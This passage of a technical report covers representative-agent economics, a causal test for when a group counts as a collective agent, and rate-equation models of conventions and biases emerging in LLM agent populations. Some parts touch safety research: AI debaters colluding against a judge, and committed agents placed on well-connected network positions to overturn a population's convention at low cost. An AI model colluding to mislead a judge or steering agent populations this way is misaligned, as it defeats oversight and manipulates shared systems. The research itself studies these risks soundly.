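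Even a representative that predicts a group's choices perfectly can mislead about its welfare. Kirman describes a case, first worked out by Michael Jerison in 1984, with two people and two situations that differ in prices and incomes. The representative makes exactly the pair's combined choices in both situations and prefers the first, but both people prefer the second. This can happen only if neither combined purchase was affordable in the other situation, so that the two choices alone do not reveal which the group prefers. The representative's ranking then depends on how total purchases respond at other prices and incomes. That response depends partly on how each person's spending changes with income, so the ranking does not measure how much each person gains.

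The disagreement can be large. In a 1997 example of Jerison's, a price doubles, and the consumers need 56% more total income than the representative does to be as well off as before. A government that provided 30% more than the representative needs would conclude from the model that it had more than made up for the price rise, although everyone would be worse off. The example requires a good that all the consumers buy more of as its price rises, which is rare. In the 1984 example, a payment of less than 0.5% of total income removes the disagreement. Jerison also proves that large gaps cannot occur when the representative has homothetic preferences, as it does in most macroeconomic models. For the price changes typical of applied work, they also cannot occur when income shares are fixed and people buy more of every good as they get richer. Kirman is right that the representative's preferences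 are not the group's, but in standard models the resulting error is often small.

When all agents have homothetic preferences, Sandomirskiy and Ushchev find that the representative's utility gives the lowest estimate of the group's gains that is consistent with the group's demand, so any error is an underestimate. Jerison (2023), in *Social welfare and the unrepresentative representative consumer*, finds that a representative can exist even when the division of income is not optimal under any measure of social welfare, so a successful fit is not by itself evidence of good distribution.

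Kirman's last objection is that when a representative-agent model fails a test, the failure does not show whether the theory of individual behaviour is wrong or the group does not behave like one individual. For example, US consumption responds less to changes in income than economists expected of a single consumer who plans over a lifetime. Many of them looked for a more complicated consumer. Richard Clarida instead modelled people of different ages who each follow the original theory, and reproduced the smooth total in the data. *Can a Representative-Agent Model Represent a Heterogeneous-Agent Economy?* (An, Chang and Kim, 2008) simulates an economy of different households that cannot fully insure themselves or freely choose their working hours, then looks for one household whose decisions would explain the totals. That household's utility had to be unstable or non-concave, meaning that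 extra units do not steadily lose value. Economists often get equally odd results when they fit a single household to US data.

### Averaging the members' preferences

Jackson and Yariv show that a modeller can almost never represent agents who share a type of preference with one agent of that type whose parameter is an average of theirs, for example by replacing agents of varying caution with one of medium caution. Suppose two agents have constant relative risk aversion, 0.2 for one and 0.8 for the other, and a modeller adds their utilities from a shared reward with equal weights. The relative risk aversion of the sum is 0.76 when the reward is 0.01, 0.5 when it is 1, and 0.24 when it is 100. Because the pair's relative risk aversion falls as the reward grows, no agent with constant relative risk aversion can represent the pair, even though each member's is constant.

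Jackson and Yariv prove that when each agent has its own allocation, a representative of the same type exists only if utility is linear in what the agent receives, which rules out risk aversion. Their theorem does not exclude a representative of some other type, but a modeller would have to identify that type.

These theorems are about preferences, and they apply whether the preferences come from a person's upbringing or from a prompt and training. So an operator who gives her trading agents different risk tolerances should not expect the average tolerance to describe the fleet as a whole. This assumes that the agents have stable preferences and act on them, an empirical question that economic research on households does not settle.

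### How variety can help

Similarity among agents can be a disadvantage because it can make their total demand change abruptly. If the price limits in a purchasing fleet are spread evenly between 2 and 10, the share of agents that buy at a price p in that range is (10 − p)/8, so a small price change has a small effect. If all agents have a limit of 6, the whole fleet stops buying when the price rises above 6. Kirman makes the same point about people whose individual demand jumps at certain prices. Their total demand is smooth when the jumps occur at different prices for different people.

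Werner Hildenbrand proved that if each higher income class contains a smaller share of the population than the one below, total demand for each good falls as its price rises, even though this need not be true of every individual. Jean-Michel Grandmont gave an example in which widely dispersed preferences lead to a unique and stable equilibrium. His agents need not maximise anything, as long as they stay within their budgets. Grandmont's result is encouraging for populations of LLM agents, whose choices may be inconsistent, but only if the agents are diverse enough, and agents that share one model may not be.

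### When the average is almost enough

The best-known defence of simple aggregate models came from Krusell and Smith (1998), who had set out to include the differences between households. *Income and Wealth Heterogeneity in the Macroeconomy* models a very large number of households that move at random between work and unemployment. They cannot insure against losing their jobs, so they save. The economy also switches between good and bad times. Wages and interest rates depend on total capital, which is the sum of all households' savings.

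This creates a difficult forecasting problem. To decide how much to save, a household has to predict future interest rates, and for that it has to predict total capital. Total capital depends on everyone's saving, and so in principle on the wealth of every household. Krusell and Smith dealt with this by assuming that households keep track of only the average, K, and then checking whether this was good enough. Their algorithm has four steps:

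1. Guess a forecasting rule, log K(t+1) = α + β · log K(t), with one pair of coefficients for good times and one for bad.
2. Work out the best saving decision for a household that believes this rule.
3. Simulate thousands of such households over thousands of periods and record the average capital.
4. Fit the rule to the simulated record. If the coefficients differ from the guess, go back to step 2 with the new ones.

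When the coefficients stop changing, the households' beliefs agree with the outcome of their decisions. If the rule still forecasts badly, the modeller adds another number to it, such as the variance of wealth, and repeats the procedure, which in this report's terms fits a closure.

The average turned out to be almost sufficient. In good times the fitted rule was log K(t+1) = 0.095 + 0.962 · log K(t), with an R² of 0.999998. The errors had a standard deviation of only 0.0028% in good times and 0.0036% in bad. This is better evidence than the R², which can be high simply because capital changes little from one quarter to the next. The errors also build up little, because the coefficient of 0.962 shrinks each one by about 4% a quarter. Even an endless run of 0.0028% errors in the same direction would add up to only about 0.07%.

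Krusell and Smith called this approximate aggregation. It works because most households in the model save nearly the same fraction of an extra dollar, however rich they are. Preston and Roca (2006) confirmed this by deriving an approximate formula for the saving decision, which is almost linear in a household's own capital. Gorman's condition requires straight lines with a common slope, so the result does not contradict his theorem. Households with hardly any savings spend much more of an extra dollar, but they own too little capital to affect the total.

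Those poor households matter a great deal for other questions. Suppose most households save 95 of every extra 100 they receive, while the poorest save 20. If a government takes 100 from a typical household and gives it to a poor one, the first cuts its spending by 5 and the second raises its spending by 80. Total spending rises by 75, even though average wealth is unchanged at the moment of the transfer. A model that tracks only average wealth can therefore forecast capital almost perfectly and still fail to predict the effect of a transfer.

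Krusell and Smith found a limit of this kind when they let households differ in patience, which made the distribution of wealth more realistic. Average capital still predicted prices well, but total consumption no longer behaved like that of a single consumer who plans over a lifetime. Later models separate cash from wealth that is costly to sell, such as a house. In these models, a household can be fairly rich and still spend most of any extra income at once because it has little cash, so average wealth is a worse predictor of how the population will respond.

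Modellers who cannot reduce the distribution to a few numbers can solve such models in other ways. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) covers one of them, in which a program improves its decisions by trial and error in a simulator. Reinforcement learning can handle problems too large for exact methods, but outside small problems it has no general guarantee of finding the right solution.

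An operator of AI agents can test the crucial condition directly, which economists can rarely do with households. She copies the population, moves part of the budget from some agents to others while holding prices fixed, and compares total purchases over enough runs to rule out chance. If the total changes, her model has to include the distribution of budgets. If she leaves it out, and the total changed because the agents' purchases respond nonlinearly to their budgets, the model has an error floor.

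## Testing whether a group behaves as a single agent

A collective agent has to keep pursuing a goal of its own when circumstances change, whereas a group with a representative agent need not. If a fleet of trading agents behaves like one trader who wants profit, a modeller can predict its response to a tax it has never faced by working out what such a trader would do. But she first has to check that the fleet behaves this way.

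*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proposes a formal test that counts a group as an agent when treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed successfully predicts what it does. The members need no leader or common objective, so a jazz ensemble, a school of fish avoiding a predator, or a market of buyers and sellers could qualify. The test is motivated by the safety concern that several simple AI systems might inadvertently form an agent whose goals and capabilities differ from those of every member.

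### Events and the mechanisms behind them

The test builds on causal games, which Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*. A causal game is a diagram of what each agent decides, knows and wants, with arrows showing cause and effect. In one of their examples, a worker is either hard-working or lazy and decides whether to go to university. A firm's automated hiring system then decides whether to offer the worker a job. The system's input shows whether the worker has a degree but not whether the worker is lazy, so the diagram has no arrow from the worker's temperament to the hiring decision.

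These are all events that happen each time someone plays the game. The diagram also has a second layer, with one mechanism for each event, meaning the rule that produces it. The mechanism for the worker's temperament is the share p of workers who are hard-working, and the mechanism for the hiring decision is the system's policy.

Mechanisms can affect one another even where the events do not. Suppose a firm gains 3 if it hires a hard worker, loses 2 if it hires a lazy one, loses 1 if it rejects a hard worker, and loses nothing if it rejects a lazy one. Suppose also that nobody goes to university, so the hiring system cannot tell workers apart. If p is the proportion of hard workers, hiring brings the firm 3p − 2(1 − p) on average and rejecting brings −p, so the system should hire everyone if p is above 1/3 and nobody if p is below. If p falls from 1/2 to 1/4, the best policy changes from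 hiring everyone to hiring nobody, although the system still cannot see any worker's temperament.

This assumes that the firm learns of the change before it settles on a policy. If p falls afterwards, the system keeps hiring everyone, at an average loss of 0.75 per worker. The effect of an intervention can therefore depend heavily on whether the agents can adapt to it. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the framework to cases where each agent knows of only some interventions. This is likely in a large population, where news of a rule change may reach only some agents.

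### What counts as an agent

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. This is stricter than requiring a system to choose actions in response to what it observes, which it could do without pursuing anything. A rock that happens to fit a pipe may block the water perfectly, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. A thermostat would not adapt either if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. However, designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. For the same reason, the process that trains a reinforcement learning system counts as an agent, but the finished policy usually does not. An LLM agent may be an intermediate case, because it can sometimes adapt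 to a change described in its prompt without further training.

Jørgensen and colleagues state the definition in terms of mechanisms. Call the setting of all the other mechanisms the context, c. A mechanism is an agent with utility U if, in every context, the policy it selects is one that a rational pursuer of U could select. What "rational" means is up to the modeller. Their main choice is best response, which requires the policy s to maximise expected utility with everything else held fixed:

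s ∈ argmax over s′ of E[U | s′, c], for every c.

She could instead accept any policy that comes within a small margin of the best, which would suit agents that learn by trial and error.

As it stands, the definition counts everything as an agent. If U is constant, every policy maximises it, so even the rock is an agent with a constant utility. Such a description makes no prediction that could fail. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if there are at least two contexts in which it responds differently to what it observes.

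This excludes the rock, but a program that picks a new policy at random whenever its surroundings change still counts as a non-trivial agent with a constant utility. To learn anything from calling a group an agent, the modeller needs to name a specific utility that rules out most of what the group might have done.

### When one agent can stand in for several

To test a group, the modeller writes two causal games, one with the members and one with the group as a single agent. She then needs two translations. The first, τ, turns member-level events into group-level events, for example by adding up a thousand purchases. The second, ω, turns interventions on the members' mechanisms into interventions on the group's, for example by turning a thousand individual taxes into one change in the fleet's utility. If V stands for the events in the member game and V* for those in the group game, the group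 game is a valid abstraction when

P(τ(V) | y) = P*(V* | ω(y))

for every permitted intervention y, including no intervention at all. On the left, she intervenes on the members, lets them settle on their policies and summarises the result. On the right, she translates the intervention and lets the single agent respond. Both sides must give the same distribution of outcomes. The condition resembles exact closure, with interventions in the place of time steps. If the members could settle in several ways, each side is a set of distributions and the two sets must be equal.

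A group whose members share a goal can still fail the test. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1. Both receive 2 if they both choose 1, 1 if they both choose 0, and nothing if their choices differ. A single agent that controlled both choices would always pick 1 for both. Two separate agents can also get stuck at 0 and 0, because neither gains by switching alone. The member game therefore has two possible outcomes while the group game has only one, so the abstraction fails.

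It succeeds if each agent assumes that the other will adapt to its choice. Both then choose 1, as the single agent would. Whether a group forms a collective agent can thus depend on how its members reason about one another, even when their goals stay the same. This may matter particularly for AI systems because they may interact with copies of themselves or be able to inspect one another's parameters.

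### An actor and a critic

An actor–critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning, shows how a group can pursue a goal that none of its members has. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor picks an action. The action affects the state of the world, which determines the reward. The actor's utility is the critic's prediction for the action it takes, and the critic's utility is higher the closer that prediction is to the actual reward. So the system as a whole pursues reward, even though neither the actor nor the critic has reward as its goal.

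Suppose there are two states, good and bad, with reward probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Action 0 leads to the good state with probability 0.2 and action 1 with probability 0.7, so their expected rewards are 0.26 and 0.66. An accurate critic reports these numbers, and the actor picks action 1. If someone swaps the rewards of the two states, the expected rewards become 0.74 and 0.34, the critic revises its predictions, and the actor switches to action 0. In both cases, the pair does what a single reward-seeking agent would do. The actor alone would not have switched, because it responds only to the critic's numbers.

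Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this holds for all values of these probabilities. The group game contains only an action, a state and a reward, and no critic. This result settles a puzzle about incentives. An earlier diagram of the system showed only the critic as an agent, and standard analysis of that diagram implied that the system was not trying to influence the state or the reward. Kenton and colleagues pointed out that this was wrong and offered the single-agent diagram as a coarser description, but they did not prove it valid.

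The proof assumes that the critic predicts correctly for both actions, but the critic's own utility does not guarantee a correct prediction for the action the actor does not take. In the original example, suppose the critic wrongly predicts 0.1 for action 1. The actor then picks action 0, the prediction for that action is correct, and neither part has a reason to change, although the pair gets 0.26 when it could get 0.66. A real actor–critic system therefore has to try enough different actions before one can treat it as a reward maximiser. The group game also cannot be used to predict what happens if someone tampers with the critic, because the game does not include one.

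### When no collective agent can arise

Jørgensen and colleagues prove a first result for showing that a group is not a collective agent. If the policies of all the members that make up the group's decision stay the same in every context, the group cannot be a non-trivial agent. The theorem also assumes that the abstraction is strong, meaning that each possible setting of the group game results from some intervention on the members. It further assumes that the translation preserves all the information in the events on which the group's decision directly depends.

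The proof compares any two contexts in the group game. Because the abstraction is strong, each context corresponds to some intervention on the member game. The members have the same policies under both interventions, so they respond to any given observation with the same probabilities. The translation keeps different observations distinct, so the group's responses are also the same in both contexts. The group is therefore not a non-trivial agent, because such an agent's responses would differ between at least two contexts.

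An example shows why the translation must not lose information. Suppose a fleet's agents always sell when a price falls on bad news and always hold when it falls for no reason, but the group game records only that the price fell. If the share of falls caused by bad news rises from 20% to 80%, so does the fleet's probability of selling after a fall. In the group game, the fleet appears to have changed its policy, although no member has changed its own.

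The theorem might be useful in debate, a safety method in which AI systems argue against each other so that a judge can find the truth. Debate may fail if the debaters collude, and the theorem could help rule that out. But the theorem's main condition is hard to meet, because debaters capable of colluding will probably adapt to each other and to the judge.

Whether an LLM agent with frozen weights meets the condition can depend on how the modeller treats its prompt. If the prompt announces a new rule, the agent's policy has changed if she counts the prompt as part of the policy, but not if she counts it as something the agent observes. More generally, Kenton and colleagues note that whether a variable counts as a decision depends on which other variables the model includes.

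### Five countries and three ways to vote

Few groups will pass the test exactly, so Jørgensen and colleagues also measure how close a group comes. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, from 99 in the smallest to 412 in the largest. Each country votes on its level of pollution, q. A citizen's utility is

aq − bq² − dQ²,

where Q is the pollution of all five countries together and a, b and d vary from citizen to citizen. Citizens therefore benefit from some pollution at home but suffer from the world total. The interventions reduce each citizen's a by up to 0.1, from a starting value between 0.35 and 0.65, as a tax or a campaign might.

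The group game replaces each country's citizens with one agent that has a utility of the same form, with its own coefficients A, B and D. Its best response is

q = A/(2B) − (D/B) · Q.

The researchers first estimated D/B for each country from how its pollution changed when the interventions affected only the other countries. They then trained a neural network to translate the 1,000 individual interventions into a value of A/B for each country. This network is the translation ω. They trained it on 1,000 sets of interventions and tested it on 500 others. The baseline always predicts the pollution levels from before any intervention. The figures are mean absolute errors, added up over the five countries:

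| Voting rule | Countries as agents | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 |

Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, citizens report their utilities, payments between them make honest reporting their best strategy, and the country chooses the level with the highest total utility. The sum of these utilities has the same form as each one, so the country is exactly a collective agent. The remaining error of 0.062 comes from fitting the translation. Countries that decide by median vote are not guaranteed to be collective agents, but treating each as one still removes 89% of the baseline error.

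Under the third rule, a lottery picks one citizen from each country, and that citizen's utility determines the country's policy. Treating the countries as agents made the predictions 9% worse than the baseline, even though the researchers had supplied the citizens' average D/B to help the model. In any one draw, a country behaves like an agent because it follows a single citizen's utility. But its goal changes with every draw, and the interventions contain no information about who will win the lottery.

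Ignoring the interventions adds only about 1.25 to the error under the other two rules, so most of the 4.645 must come from not knowing which dictator the lottery picks. A model that predicted a range of outcomes might do better than these figures suggest, but it would describe a country with many possible goals.

The simulation is an easy case for the group game in several ways. All citizens' utilities have the same shape, which the modeller knows. The population never changes, and the interventions affect only one coefficient. The researchers also assume that the interventions leave each country's D/B unchanged, which they know to be true only for the first rule.

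The baseline is also weak. Under the first rule, pollution is a linear function of the average intervention in each country, so an ordinary regression on those five averages would predict it perfectly without using goals. The low errors therefore show that a modeller can treat the countries as agents, but not that predicting pollution requires it.

The agent description is more useful for predicting how one country would react to another. Suppose a country has A/(2B) = 5 and D/B = 0.25, and the others emit 4 units. Its best response is (5 − 0.25 × 4)/1.25 = 3.2 units. If the others raise their emissions to 9, it cuts its own to 2.2. The regression cannot predict this response directly, because its inputs are taxes or campaigns, not other countries' decisions.

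### Consistent members, inconsistent group

Philosophers have usually required more of a group agent than predictable behaviour. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List argues that any agent must have states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and a capacity to act on both. He argues that firms and nation states can meet these conditions, and that we have provisional reason to believe they are agents if we cannot explain their behaviour otherwise. In his view, workers on strike do not form an agent, even if they coordinate and share an intention, because the individual workers are still the ones who act.

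List's approach and the behavioural test both derive from Daniel Dennett's proposal that something is an agent if treating it as one makes its behaviour usefully predictable. The two can still give different results. An actor–critic pair passes the behavioural test, but describing the actor and the critic also explains everything the pair does, so it is doubtful that describing it as a single agent is indispensable.

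Even if every member has coherent beliefs, the group may not. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, illustrate this with a court of three judges. By law, a defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it. The judges vote as follows:

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
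| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority holds that there was a valid contract, that the defendant breached it, and that the defendant is not liable, an inconsistency known as the discursive dilemma. The defendant loses if the court votes on the two premises and draws the conclusion from them, but wins if it votes directly on the conclusion. In another of their examples, three employees all reject a pay sacrifice, although a majority accepts each of the three claims that would together justify it.

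The problem goes beyond majority voting. List and Pettit consider procedures that accept any combination of consistent individual judgments and treat all members and all propositions alike. They prove that no such procedure can always produce a complete and consistent set of group judgments that includes everything the set logically implies. A panel of AI agents that votes on connected questions faces the same difficulty, as does a group that makes its decisions months apart. For example, a party might vote for tax cuts in January and more defence spending in June, then have to decide in September whether to cut other spending.

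A group can avoid the dilemma by giving up one of these requirements:

- It can vote only on the premises and deduce the rest, if its members agree on which propositions are the premises.
- It can give one member authority over all its judgments.
- It can accept only propositions with very large majorities. With three propositions, more than two-thirds of the votes guarantees consistency, but the court in the example would then reach no judgment at all.

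If an odd number of members can be lined up so that, on every proposition, those in favour stand on one side and those against on the other, the majority always agrees with the member in the middle. The group is then as consistent as that member. This may help explain why the median vote did well in the pollution experiment. Each citizen has a preferred level on a single scale, so the country follows the citizen in the middle, although an intervention can change who that is.

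The authority option also clarifies why the random dictator fails. A country with a permanent dictator would be a perfect agent by the behavioural test, since its pollution would always follow one citizen's utility. Under the random dictator, the country has no stable goal because the dictator keeps changing. A modeller of AI agents therefore has reason to find out how a group reaches its decisions before testing it. A fleet that always defers to the same coordinating agent is a better candidate for modelling as a single agent than one in which that role passes at random between agents with different instructions.

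### The cost of the test

The Cooperative AI Foundation counts the definition in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* among those that need too many observations and interventions, or abstractions that are too hard to construct, although one of the paper's authors works at the foundation.

The number of possible interventions grows very quickly with the number of agents. If each of 20 agents can have one of two instructions, a complete test has to cover about a million combinations. Sampling reduces the number of tests, but even the pollution experiment used 1,550 sets of interventions for each of the first two voting rules, including those for estimating D/B. The whole experiment took minutes on a laptop because every citizen was a formula. With 1,000 LLM agents, at Itkin's estimate of tens of dollars and tens of hours per run, 1,550 runs would cost tens of thousands of dollars and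 take years if run one after another.

The abstraction is the harder part. In the pollution experiment, the modeller could give each country the same kind of utility as its citizens. Nobody has a formula for an LLM agent's utility, if it has a stable one, so a modeller of LLM agents would have to guess the form of the group's utility. If the test failed, she would not know whether the group had no goal or her guess was wrong. The framework also describes agents in equilibrium, but agents that keep learning from one another can cycle instead of settling into one. Information-based measures of emergence do not require guessing a goal, but for that reason they cannot identify what a group is pursuing.

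A modeller can do less testing because the definition lets her choose which interventions to permit. An operator who can change only prices and budgets does not need a group model that stays accurate when someone rewrites the agents' prompts. She can test a few dozen changes of the kind she might make, and use the model only for changes of that kind.

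## Modelling agents that imitate and coordinate

A modeller can predict a population from how its agents react to one another, even if the population has no goal of its own. Many agents imitate, adopting a word, a file format or an opinion because others have adopted it, without working out the best reply to what everyone else will do. For such agents, she can write rate equations, which describe how fast the share of agents in each state changes. To do this, she lists the possible states, measures what agents do in each, works out how often agents in different states meet, and adds up the moves into and out of each state.

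### Conventions that nobody chose

In the naming game, two randomly chosen agents each pick a word from a list without seeing the other's choice, and both score if the words match. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had groups of 24 LLM agents play this game with a list of ten letters. Both players gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. Each agent saw its last five games in its prompt, including its partners' choices, but was not told that it belonged to a group or that its partners changed.

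All groups nevertheless settled on a single letter. With three of the four LLMs tested, this took about 15 rounds, where a round is as many games as there are agents. Groups of 200 agents needed about as many rounds as smaller ones.

The letters were equally useful, so each should have become the convention equally often, but some did so far more often than others. To find out why, the researchers reduced the list to two letters, Q and M. Agents with no history showed no significant preference between them with any of the four LLMs. Yet M became the convention in all 40 runs with Llama 3, all 40 with Llama 3.1, 36 of 40 with Llama 2 and 26 of 40 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The first three results could not be chance, but the Claude result could be, since 40 tosses of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time.

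The bias comes from how agents respond to their history. After failing to match with M and then with Q, Llama 3.1 agents returned to M with probability 0.848. When the letters were swapped, they returned to Q with probability 0.451. A neutral agent would have the same probability in both cases. Tests of single agents with empty memories cannot detect this asymmetry, because it appears only after two games.

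Ashery and colleagues also measured how many committed agents, which always use the other letter, it takes to overturn an established convention:

| LLM | Agents | Needed to overturn M | Needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |

In experiments with people, this critical mass was about 25%. For LLM agents, it depends heavily on the model and on which convention the committed agents are trying to replace. Llama 3.1 agents abandoned Q without any committed agents. The Llama 3 figures are not fully comparable with the others, because the Llama 3 agents remembered only three games and the researchers ran each test three times instead of ten.

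### A rate equation for agents with one memory

A simplified case shows how to derive a rate equation. Suppose that agents remember only their last game and respond to it as Llama 3.1 agents did after one game:

| Own word | Partner's word | Probability of choosing M next |
|---|---|---|
| M | M | 0.990 |
| M | Q | 0.005 |
| Q | M | 0.951 |
| Q | Q | 0.003 |

Agents usually repeat a word that matched and switch to their partner's word after a mismatch. Let p be the probability that a randomly chosen agent picks M. Because pairing is random, an agent and its partner both pick M with probability p², the agent picks M and the partner Q with probability p(1 − p), and so on. After the game, the agent's probability of picking M next time is therefore, on average,

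0.990p² + 0.005p(1 − p) + 0.951(1 − p)p + 0.003(1 − p)².

This simplifies to 0.037p² + 0.950p + 0.003. Subtracting p, the value before the game, gives the rate of change:

dp/dt = 0.037p² − 0.050p + 0.003.

In one unit of time, each agent plays once on average. If the population starts evenly split, the right-hand side is −0.013, so M slowly becomes less common. p falls towards 0.063, where the right-hand side is zero. This is a fixed point, a state that the equation leaves unchanged. (The other solution, 1.29, is impossible for a probability.) The fixed point is stable because the rate of change is negative just above it and positive just below it, so the population returns to it after a small disturbance.

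This model closes with a single variable, but it predicts that agents will choose Q about 94% of the time, whereas in the real experiment agents with five memories settled on M in every run. Leaving out part of what agents remember can therefore make a model wrong even about which option wins.

### The full equation

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, kept all five remembered games. Each game has four possible combinations of the agent's word and its partner's word, so an agent can have 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 different memories, counting empty and partly filled ones.

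The researchers could measure how the LLM responds to each memory without having it play thousands of games. An LLM assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, so they prompted it with a description of each memory, read off the probabilities of the two permitted words, and rescaled them to add up to one. They did this for four LLMs and eleven pairs of words, such as "her" and "his", taken from a test for social stereotypes. Simulated agents then looked up their probabilities in the resulting tables instead of querying the LLM.

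In one check on memories of three games, the researchers compared 64 of these probabilities with 1,000 live answers each. Four differed significantly at the 5% level, about as many as expected by chance. Simulations that used the tables also closely matched live LLM populations in the three cases tested.

Let xₖ be the share of agents with memory k. Its rate equation is

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j).

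The first term is the loss of agents from memory k, which is proportional to how many have it because an agent replaces its old memory when it plays a game. The double sum is the gain in agents with memory k. An agent with memory i meets one with memory j with probability xᵢxⱼ, and Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that the first agent then has memory k.

To find Pₖ(i, j), let qᵢ be the probability that an agent with memory i picks the first word. Both agents pick it with probability qᵢqⱼ, only the first agent does with probability qᵢ(1 − qⱼ), only the second does with probability (1 − qᵢ)qⱼ, and neither does with probability (1 − qᵢ)(1 − qⱼ). Each outcome adds one game to the first agent's memory and, if the memory is already full, removes the oldest game. For each pair (i, j), the first agent can end up with four possible new memories, and Pₖ(i, j) is zero for every other k.

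The model has 1,365 variables whether the population has a thousand agents or a billion. It assumes that the population is very large, that all agents follow the same probabilities, and that any agent is equally likely to meet any other.

### Which conventions last

Full consensus is a fixed point if agents whose memories contain only one word always choose that word again. To test whether it is stable, Flint and colleagues introduce a small share εᵢ of agents with each other memory i. If n is the memory that everyone else has, then for every k other than n,

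dεₖ/dt = −εₖ + Σᵢ εᵢ [Pₖ(i, n) + Pₖ(n, i)].

Deviants are rare enough that they almost never meet each other, so the equation only needs to cover their games with conformists. The first probability in the brackets is for the deviant's new memory. The second is for the conformist's, which is included because a conformist that meets a deviant may end up with a deviant memory.

The deviants' numbers eventually grow or shrink as e^(λt), where λ is the largest eigenvalue of this system of equations. The number λ + 1 has a simple meaning: it is how many deviant memories each one leaves behind, on average, when a game replaces it. As with an infection, deviance spreads if this number is above one and dies out if it is below one. The results include all three possibilities:

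| LLM and words | λ for consensus on the first word | λ for consensus on the second | Outcome in large populations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, "White"/"African" | −0.616 | −0.918 | "African" |
| Llama 3.1, "White"/"African" | 0.433 | −0.453 | "African" |
| Llama 3.1, "less"/"more" | 0.207 | 0.169 | No consensus |

For Llama 3.1, each deviation from "White" produces 1.43 new ones, so that convention cannot last. With "less" and "more", neither convention can last, and large populations keep using both words. Large populations also keep using both "old" and "young", where one consensus is unstable and the other is borderline.

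Both conventions are stable for GPT-4o, so the outcome depends on where the population starts and can't be predicted from stability alone. Each stable fixed point has a basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which the population moves to it. All agents start with empty memories, and for GPT-4o this starting point lies in the basin of "African". A large population that starts this way will therefore not settle on "White", although one that had already settled on it would stay there.

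### From chance to certainty

The rate equation gives one outcome for each starting point, but in small populations the outcome also depends on chance. If the first few games happen to favour one word, most agents soon have it in memory and the group can settle on it within a few rounds. Such accidents have less effect in larger populations. GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African" had no individual preference, but "African" won with probability 0.626 in a small population and 0.720, 0.981 and 1.00 in successively larger ones.

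The population size at which the outcome becomes certain ranges from 2 agents (Llama 3.1 with "short" and "tall") to about 10,000 (the Qwen model QwQ-32B with "Black" and "White"). Random variation shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of agents, so a population that starts near the edge of a basin must be much larger to avoid crossing it by chance.

Interaction can also reverse a preference. Single Llama 3.1 agents prefer "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favour "gay". The four LLMs start with nearly the same slight preference between "her" and "his", yet populations of QwQ or Microsoft's Phi-4 agents mostly settle on "her", while populations of GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 agents mostly settle on "his".

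These results imply that pilot tests with small populations are unreliable. Suppose a developer runs a small population 40 times and the favoured word's true chance of winning is 0.626. A standard significance test would miss the bias about two times in three, even though a large population would choose that word every time. A better method is to measure how agents respond to each memory and then solve the rate equation.

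The equation can handle several kinds of agents if each kind has its own shares and probabilities. A mixed population may not behave like an average of the pure ones. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) describes an experiment in which the strength and content of the consensus did not change steadily in one direction as the proportion of LLM agents among people rose.

### When agents keep the same partners

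The product xᵢxⱼ is correct only if the memories of two partners are unrelated. This assumption fails on a fixed network, where agents play each other repeatedly and so remember some of the same games. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect by running the same tables of probabilities on networks of 1,000 to 100,000 agents.

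The equation assumes random pairing, but this usually doesn't affect which word it predicts will win. Of the 44 combinations of LLM and word pair, 42 reached consensus in every run, and in 40 of those the same word won most runs on every network and with random pairing. The errors in the other two are large. With random pairing, "she" beat "he" in every GPT-4o run with 5,000 agents or more, but "he" won every run when each of 100,000 agents had four fixed contacts.

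A network can also produce consensus where the equation predicts none. Llama 3.1 populations never agreed on "old" or "young" with random pairing at the sizes tested, but always did when each agent had four fixed contacts. To find the cause, Passaro and colleagues kept the number of contacts the same but reshuffled them before every game. The populations no longer reached consensus, so consensus depends on neighbours developing related memories, which the product xᵢxⱼ does not account for.

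Predictions of speed are accurate only when agents have more contacts. With four contacts per agent, QwQ populations took between 1.3 and 12.2 times as long to agree as with random pairing. With 16 contacts they took at most 1.8 times as long, and with 256 the times differed by at most 5%.

Network structure matters most for attacks. On a network of 10,000 agents where a few had many more contacts than the rest, the median critical mass was 2.6% when the committed agents had the most contacts, 16% when the researchers placed them at random, and 35% when they had the fewest. A model that pairs agents at random cannot represent this difference.

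Even with random placement, such a model can overestimate or underestimate how robust a convention is. For Phi-4, the median share needed to overturn the favoured word was 28.8% with random pairing but 12.8% with four fixed contacts. For Llama 3.1, it was 23.7% with random pairing and 30.7% with fixed contacts.

### Agents that see everyone's opinion

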